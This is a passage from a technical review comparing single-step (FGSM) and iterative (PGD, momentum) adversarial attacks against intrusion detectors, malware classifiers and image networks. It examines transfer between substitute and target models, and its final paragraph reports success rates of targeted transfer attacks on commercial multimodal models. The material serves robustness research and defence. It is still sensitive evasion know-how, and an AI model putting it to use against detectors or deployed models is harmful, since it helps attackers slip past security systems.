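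The tables don't report errors for individual classes, although some classes in this dataset are hard to recognise even without an adversarial attack. *Group & Reweight* (2024) compared eight methods on unaltered CIC-IDS2017 records. Six had an F1 of zero on both cross-site scripting and SQL injection, two rare attacks on websites. The method with the highest F1 on cross-site scripting (0.41) had the lowest on brute-force attacks against websites (0.39), where those six scored about 0.7. If the detector of Awad and colleagues also missed the two rarest website attacks, this would hardly affect its weighted F1 of 0.98. Neither the fast gradient sign method nor projected gradient descent could then have lowered the scores for those two classes any further.

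### Equal budgets with little evidence on F1

Two other studies ran both attacks at ε = 0.1. *FortiNIDS* (Alajaji, 2025) trained a neural network to separate benign traffic from distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target from many machines at once. *Residual-guided hybrid framework for adversarially robust deep learning-based network intrusion detection* (Saha, Pervaiz and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors, including its own hybrid of adversarial training and a filter that rejects suspicious records. The table omits the second study's random forest and support vector machine.

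| Study and detector | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alajaji, neural network | 98.40% | 85.70% | 79.20% | 6.5 |
| Saha and colleagues, CNN | 94.56% | 72.65% | 69.21% | 3.4 |
| Saha and colleagues, LSTM | 95.12% | 75.31% | 71.87% | 3.4 |
| Saha and colleagues, hybrid | 97.88% | 84.92% | 81.75% | 3.2 |

These gaps are smaller than those of Raj and colleagues at the same nominal budget, and the PGD settings may be one reason. Both studies used ten steps of 0.01, just enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original record. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested several step sizes on a neural network trained on UNSW-NB15 and found that PGD with small steps did less damage than FGSM. The gap closed once the step size reached 0.05.

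The gap Alajaji reports between FGSM and PGD is uncertain for two reasons. The settings for FGSM include a step size of 0.01, which has no role in the usual one-step attack. If the software took a single step of that length, FGSM used only a tenth of its perturbation budget. A later passage also gives accuracy under the two attacks as 83–86%, which doesn't match the 79.20% reported for PGD.

Alajaji gives the F1 scores under attack only in a chart, but writes that precision, recall and F1 all fell most under PGD. Alajaji had balanced the data, and the clean accuracy and F1 (98.50%) imply that about half the test records were malicious. Accuracy is therefore a much better guide to missed attacks here than in the constructed example, but the results don't show what would happen to F1 if attacks were rare.

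Saha and colleagues report one "robust F1" per detector instead of one for each attack. For all five detectors, this score lies within 0.25 points of the midpoint between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD, so it may combine results from the two attacks. It therefore can't show whether PGD lowered F1 more than FGSM did.

Rare classes were also no longer rare in their data, which came from a public collection with 1,000 altered records for each of nine attack categories. The clean accuracies in the robustness results match those reported for only reconnaissance attacks, in which an intruder probes a network for weaknesses. The FGSM and PGD results may therefore cover only that category.

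### Whether altered records could be real traffic

A slightly altered image is still an image, but a slightly altered traffic record may describe a connection that cannot exist. A record summarises packets that a computer sent, and many of its features depend on one another. If a connection carries 1,000 bytes in 2 seconds, its rate must be 500 bytes per second. An attack that treats each feature separately could change these values to 1,100 bytes, 2.1 seconds and 450 bytes per second. Each change may be within ε, but 1,100 bytes in 2.1 seconds is about 524 bytes per second, so the combination is impossible. Single values can be impossible too, such as the negative port numbers that *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) mentions.

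Direct checks contradict the claim by Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, that an L∞ limit keeps network traffic semantically valid. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) examined eight identities, such as the one linking bytes, duration and rate, that held for every unaltered test record. On average, each identity was broken by 74% to 93% of the altered records, depending on the attack and the budget. At ε = 0.05 the average was already 74% to 81%. Sheatsley (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, found violations in up to 82% of adversarial examples in network and phishing data. FGSM and PGD are especially prone to such violations because, as *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out, they tend to modify every feature.

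It is less clear how much enforcing such rules reduces the measured damage. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* reports that the attacks' severity fell by 52.49% to 99.84% in most cases, and Sheatsley found that model accuracy rose by up to 34%. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* repaired the altered records so that the eight identities held again. This hardly changed the results of SimBA, an attack that uses only a detector's outputs, at ε = 0.5. One neural network detected 20.7% of the repaired records and 18.7% of the unrepaired ones, and another detected 65.6% and 66.7%, respectively. Showing that a record that evades a detector is impossible therefore does not prove the detector safe, because a consistent record close to it may also evade detection.

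Removing features doesn't solve the problem either. Awad and colleagues removed about 20 features that a tree-based model had ranked as most important, to preserve the function of the traffic. But a feature's importance to a classifier is different from its role in a working connection, and the values of the 58 remaining features could still contradict one another.

Working closer to the raw traffic does not guarantee valid records either. In *STS-AT*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned the bytes of each packet into a 64 × 64 picture and shrank it to 40 × 40 before classification. Shrinking discards information, so an altered picture no longer corresponds to one particular packet. Their undefended detector was less accurate under FGSM (24.4%) than under any other attack they tested, including PGD.

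The 30 features in Raj and colleagues' data include each connection's identifier, converted to a number, and the time of capture. If the attacks in the dataset took place at particular times, a detector could recognise them from the capture time. Some of the high clean accuracy, and some of its loss under tiny changes, may then have little to do with how the traffic behaved. Raj and colleagues argue that an attacker could plausibly make changes as small as theirs, but they acknowledge that FGSM and PGD produce "broken network packet samples".

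Even if a record is consistent, an intruder would need to produce it with real packets that still carry out the intrusion, usually without knowing which features the detector computes. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that these obstacles give an attacker less room with network data than with images. Measured drops may therefore overstate the practical risk, although researchers chose the limit ε, and a real intruder could make larger changes as long as the intrusion still worked. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treat results from unconstrained changes as a "model-space vulnerability", a weakness of the classifier that someone sending real traffic may or may not be able to exploit.

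## Two studies in which the one-step attack did more damage

FGSM sometimes lowers a score more than PGD does, and the explanation depends on which model's gradients the attacks used. If both attacks use the target's own gradients and the same ε, PGD could have found the FGSM example, so a weaker PGD result means its search failed. In a transfer attack, which uses a substitute model's gradients, PGD can succeed completely on the substitute and still do less damage than FGSM to the target.

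### Fifteen pairings of network and image dataset

In their EVAISION comparison, Zarras and colleagues ran both attacks five times on each pairing of five networks with three image datasets. PGD lowered accuracy more in eight of the 15 pairings, FGSM lowered it more in six, and one was a tie. By contrast, PGD did far more damage than FGSM to both of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

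A fully connected network on MNIST lost 68 points of accuracy under FGSM but only 33 under PGD, and its F1 fell by 66 and 34 points. The two measures agree closely because MNIST's ten classes are similar in size and neither attack seems to have pushed most digits into a single class. If both attacks had the same budget, then for at least 35% of the test images FGSM found a damaging change and PGD did not. Differences between training runs are unlikely to produce a gap that large.

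FGSM may simply have used a larger ε. PGD's steps may also have been too short to use the whole budget, and Zarras and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the step size. Short steps could also explain why PGD did more damage than FGSM in some pairings and less in others. Colour photographs often need only a tiny change, so an attack that covers a third of its budget can still fool most networks. MNIST digits usually need a larger change, so the same attack would do much less damage than FGSM there. Running PGD again with the same ε and steps that add up to at least 2ε would test this. If PGD still did less damage, gradient masking would be the more likely cause.

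Zarras and colleagues also offer explanations based on the networks' architectures. An architecture can make PGD's search harder, for example by producing misleading gradients, but it can't make FGSM's change more damaging than the most damaging change within the budget. It is also odd for PGD to do worse than FGSM on a fully connected network. If the network is close to linear within the budget, the two attacks should do nearly the same damage, as they did on Rivas and Frank's small census network.

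The count of eight wins to six weights every pairing equally, but some pairings, such as MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, had so little accuracy to lose that a win there is weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

### Malware examples made on a neural network

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a random forest of 200 decision trees that used 30 numerical features of a Windows program to label it benign or malicious. A random forest has no gradients, so they trained a small neural network to imitate its labels, ran FGSM and PGD on the network, and gave the altered feature values to the forest. PGD took ten steps of ε/4, enough to span the whole perturbation budget. The test set had 1,195 programs, about half of them malicious.

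| Score at ε = 0.15 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.2% | 47.1% | 56.3% |
| Precision | 0.877 | 0.492 | 0.594 |
| Recall | 0.893 | 0.475 | 0.564 |
| F1 | 0.885 | 0.483 | 0.579 |

FGSM lowered accuracy by 41 points and F1 by 40, compared with 32 and 31 for PGD. If malicious programs are the positive class, the forest missed 10.7% of them before the attack, 52.5% under FGSM and 43.6% under PGD.

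FGSM had the higher success rate at all eight budgets, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.20 standard deviations of each feature. Its highest rate was 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for PGD. These rates count every program the forest got wrong, including the 11.8% it got wrong before the attack, so FGSM's rate of 18.9% at ε = 0.01 corresponds to only about seven percentage points of damage.

With 1,195 test programs, the 9.2-point accuracy gap at ε = 0.15 is more than four standard errors, so the choice of programs probably didn't cause it. But all the results come from one substitute network and one forest.

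### How much of the gap comes from smaller changes

PGD also changed the programs' features less. Alevcan and colleagues report that its changes had an L2 norm 21.4% smaller than FGSM's on average, although the eight ratios they published give an average reduction of 20.4%. Both attacks could change each feature by at most ε, but FGSM always changes a feature by the full ε, while PGD can end with a smaller change if the gradient's sign changes during the attack.

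The size of the change matters against a random forest because each tree compares features with fixed thresholds. The forest's prediction changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, and larger changes cross more thresholds. A fairer comparison would therefore match the attacks by L2 norm. FGSM's L2 norm is proportional to ε, so interpolating between the published budgets can give an estimate of its success rate at PGD's norm.

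| ε | PGD | FGSM, same ε | FGSM, same L2 norm as PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 24.4% | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| 0.05 | 27.8% | 32.1% | 30.3% |
| 0.075 | 32.5% | 38.9% | 34.6% |
| 0.10 | 36.2% | 45.4% | 39.7% |
| 0.15 | 43.7% | 52.9% | 47.8% |
| 0.20 | 45.2% | 52.7% | 52.9% |

Across these six budgets, matching the L2 norm cuts FGSM's average lead from 6.8 to 3.5 points, so the size of the changes may account for about half of the gap. At ε = 0.20, size accounts for none of the gap, because FGSM's success had already levelled off.

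PGD's changes were 16% smaller than FGSM's, and something other than the network's curvature may have shortened them. At ε = 0.01, a hundredth of a standard deviation, the gradient of such a small network should rarely change sign, so four steps of ε/4 should move nearly every feature by the full ε.

### Fitting the substitute too closely

Alevcan and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. In their account, each PGD step follows the substitute's gradient, so the attack ends up exploiting details that the target doesn't share. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original input, which is more likely to reflect something both models have learned.

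The two-feature model used earlier to explain PGD can serve as a substitute. Its margin, which is positive when the model is right, was

$$m = 1.2 - u - 0.2v + 0.8uv$$

From (0, 0) with ε = 1, FGSM moves to (1, 1) and fails, while PGD reaches (1, −1) and succeeds. Suppose the attacker tries both points on a target with margin 1.1 − *u* − 0.2*v* + *kuv*. This target has the same gradient as the substitute at the clean input, and *k* sets how much of the substitute's curvature the target shares.

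| Example | Margin on substitute | Margin on target, *k* = 0 | Margin on target, *k* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, (1, 1) | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| PGD, (1, −1) | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

If the target has none of the substitute's curvature, only the FGSM example fools it, even though that example failed on the substitute. If the target has half of that curvature, only the PGD example fools it. Extra steps can therefore help or hurt a transfer attack, depending on how similar the two models are away from the original input.

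The published scores don't support overfitting as an explanation for the malware result, though it is plausible because a random forest and a neural network differ a great deal. If PGD had overfitted, it should have fooled the substitute more often than FGSM did. Alevcan and colleagues publish a transferability score, which is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the substitute. Dividing the forest success rate by that score gives a success rate on the substitute of about 66% for both attacks at every budget. This constant rate also conflicts with their statement that success on the substitute rose with ε.

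Another of their scores, the resilience index, ranks the attacks in the wrong order. The index is higher when a detector withstands an attack better. They report 54.99 under FGSM and 49.76 under PGD, but applying their formula to their own results gives 46.9 and 54.7. The accuracy results may still be right, but the study is weak evidence about why FGSM did more damage.

As with the altered traffic records in intrusion detection, nobody turned the altered features back into working programs. Alevcan and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how well the attacks transfer.

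### Transfer between ImageNet networks

Kurakin and colleagues had already suggested overfitting in 2016, after testing transfer among four Inception networks. Two had the same architecture but different random starting weights, one used a different activation function, and one was the newer Inception v4. For each attack, they made 1,000 adversarial examples on one network with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale and tested them on the other three. The table shows the average results over all 12 combinations of source and target.

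| Attack | Error rate on source | Transfer rate | Error rate on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| Basic iterative method | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 99.5% | 12% | 31% |

The transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the source network that also fooled the target. The attacks that fooled the source network most often had the lowest transfer rates. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's parameters, but they did not test the idea.

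The transfer rate exaggerates the difference between FGSM and the basic iterative method because it counts only images that fooled the source network. FGSM fools the source on fewer images, probably the easiest ones to attack on any network. The iterative method also fools it on harder images, which lower its transfer rate. When Kurakin and colleagues counted errors on all 1,000 images, FGSM's lead shrank from 15 points to about five. Between the two networks with the same architecture, the lead was at most two points.

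FGSM's lead was larger for top-5 errors, where the correct class isn't among the network's five most likely answers. FGSM caused these errors on 26% of images on average, and the basic iterative method on 17%. Iterative examples often pushed the correct class out of first place on the target network but not much further down.

The least-likely-class attack transferred poorly by every measure. It raised the target networks' error rate only to 31%, from about 22% on clean images. It pushes each image towards one particular wrong class, and a different network may need a different change to reach that class.

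### Transfer on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues found the opposite on ordinary networks. The table shows the target's accuracy, so lower figures mean a more successful attack. The CIFAR-10 examples used ε = 8, and PGD took seven steps. On MNIST, ε was 0.3 and PGD took 40 steps.

| Source | Target | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simple | Simple, separately trained | 32.9% | 6.6% |
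| CIFAR-10, simple | Wide | 34.9% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Simple | 27.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Wide, separately trained | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, large | Large, separately trained | 41.9% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, very large | Very large, separately trained | 44.6% | 35.0% |

PGD lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points more than FGSM in all six cases. On CIFAR-10, PGD examples generated on a separately trained network did more damage than FGSM examples generated on the target itself. The simple network had 27.5% accuracy under white-box FGSM and 6.6% on the transferred PGD examples.

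The results were mixed when the target had been trained on PGD examples.

| PGD-trained target | Source | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Separately trained copy | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| MNIST | Different architecture, B | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Separately trained copy | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Same architecture, ordinary training | 85.6% | 86.0% |

PGD did more damage when the source model matched the target in both architecture and training. FGSM did slightly more when the source differed in one of the two. This fits the two-feature example, where extra steps helped only if the models shared some curvature. All the differences are small, though, and the 0.4-point gap in the last row could be due to chance.

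Similarity alone can't explain why PGD transferred so well here and so poorly for Kurakin and colleagues, who also tested two networks with the same architecture. Their iterative attack may have been weak, because it left about a quarter of the images correctly classified on the source network. The PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues left only about one in 80 to one in 25 images correctly classified on their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The two groups also used different kinds of images and numbers of classes, so the exact cause remains unclear.

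An attack's success against the network used to create it is a poor guide to its success against another network. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss was almost as damaging as ordinary PGD when the examples were created on the wide PGD-trained network itself. When the examples came from the separately trained copy, the network's accuracy was 78.7% under the Carlini–Wagner version and 64.2% under ordinary PGD.

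### Adding momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, proposed a way to keep the strength of an iterative attack without losing so much transfer. Their method keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of its signs:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1} \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

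Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, stops steps with large gradients from dominating the total. The factor μ controls how much weight the attack gives to earlier gradients. With μ = 0, the attack is the ordinary iterative method, and with μ = 1, it adds up all the gradients so far. In the tests, the attack transferred best at about μ = 1.

Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 3, −2, 3 and −2. The ordinary method moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 1, 4 and 2. All are positive, so the pixel moves up every time.

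Dong and colleagues tested the attack with ε = 16 and ten steps on 1,000 ImageNet images that all of their networks classified correctly. The table shows success rates for examples made on Inception v3.

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Iterative with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

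Attacks made on each of the four networks were tested on the other three, giving 12 transfers. FGSM beat the ordinary iterative attack in ten of them, and the momentum version beat both in all 12. The ordinary attack fooled its source network on at least 98.6% of images, so a weak search can't explain its poor transfer here.

The size of the changes may again be part of the explanation. Dong and colleagues set the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel that reverses direction once in ten steps ends up changed by 0.8ε. Momentum prevents many of these reversals and so makes the overall change larger. They suggest that this may help transfer, but they did not compare the attacks at equal L2 norms.

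Their attacks on several networks at once are better evidence for overfitting. They averaged the logits of three networks, computed adversarial examples on the combined model and tested them on a fourth network.

| Target left out | FGSM | Iterative | Iterative with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
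| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

The ordinary iterative attack now beat FGSM on every target, with the same budget and step rule as before. An example that has to fool three networks can't depend as much on the details of one. Dong and colleagues compare this to training a model on more data to help it generalise. The averaged gradient may also change sign less often, which would make the perturbations larger, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the two explanations.

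### Recent evidence on transfer

FGSM also outperforms the plain iterative attack in a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255 and tested them on seven other networks and five defences. Their published averages include the source network, where iterative attacks succeed almost every time, so the table separates it from the 12 targets.

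| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | Average of 12 targets |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| Iterative | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 90.4% |

FGSM did better than the plain iterative attack on all 12 targets, though by less than a point on two of the defences. Adding momentum to the iterative attack raised its average to only 4.4 points above FGSM's, but two newer iterative attacks, MEF and OPS, did far better. MEF looks for flat regions, where the loss stays high even if the image changes a little more. An example in a wide, flat region of the substitute's loss is more likely to also work on the target than one at a narrow peak, which may fail if the target's peak is in a slightly different place. OPS computes its gradients through many random transformations and perturbations, so its examples can't depend on fine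 details of one network.

A substitute's architecture still matters when the attack uses momentum. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), momentum-attack examples made on a ResNet-34 fooled two other convolutional networks, VGG16 and MobileNet-v2, on about 46% of images, but two vision transformers, ViT-S and ConViT-B, on only 17% and 12%. Adapting the update size for each pixel raised the average success rate over seven targets by only about two percentage points.

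Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, attribute the weaker results with more steps to the sign function rather than to overfitting. They made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception v3. The ordinary iterative attack succeeded on 37.1% of images with two steps but only 15.5% with 20, and the momentum version also got worse with more steps. Since sign(*g*) equals *g*/|*g*|, a signed step multiplies the gradient by α/|*g*|, which grows as the gradient shrinks. The attack can therefore overshoot and swing back and forth near a maximum, where the steps should get smaller.

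To prevent this, Tao and colleagues replace the sign with a per-pixel multiplier that never increases. They prove that, if the loss is concave, the loss at the average of the points visited in *T* steps is within order 1/√*T* of the maximum. The change also improved transfer in their experiments. However, the theorem is about the substitute's loss and doesn't show that a higher loss on the substitute makes an example more likely to fool the target.

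The step rule could cause much of the same decline by making the total changes smaller as steps are added. Each step is ε divided by the number of steps, as in Dong and colleagues' work. In the extreme case, if a pixel's gradient sign is random at each step, the pixel typically ends about 0.71ε from its original value after two steps and 0.22ε after 20. A test that keeps the L2 norm of the changes fixed would show how much of the decline remains.

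More steps can also improve transfer considerably, especially in a targeted attack, where the attacker wants a specific wrong answer. Wang and colleagues use 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for others. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on six commercial models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.4. With 100 image pairs per model, the average success rate rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then was slightly lower at 400 steps (82.5%) and 500 steps (84.5%).
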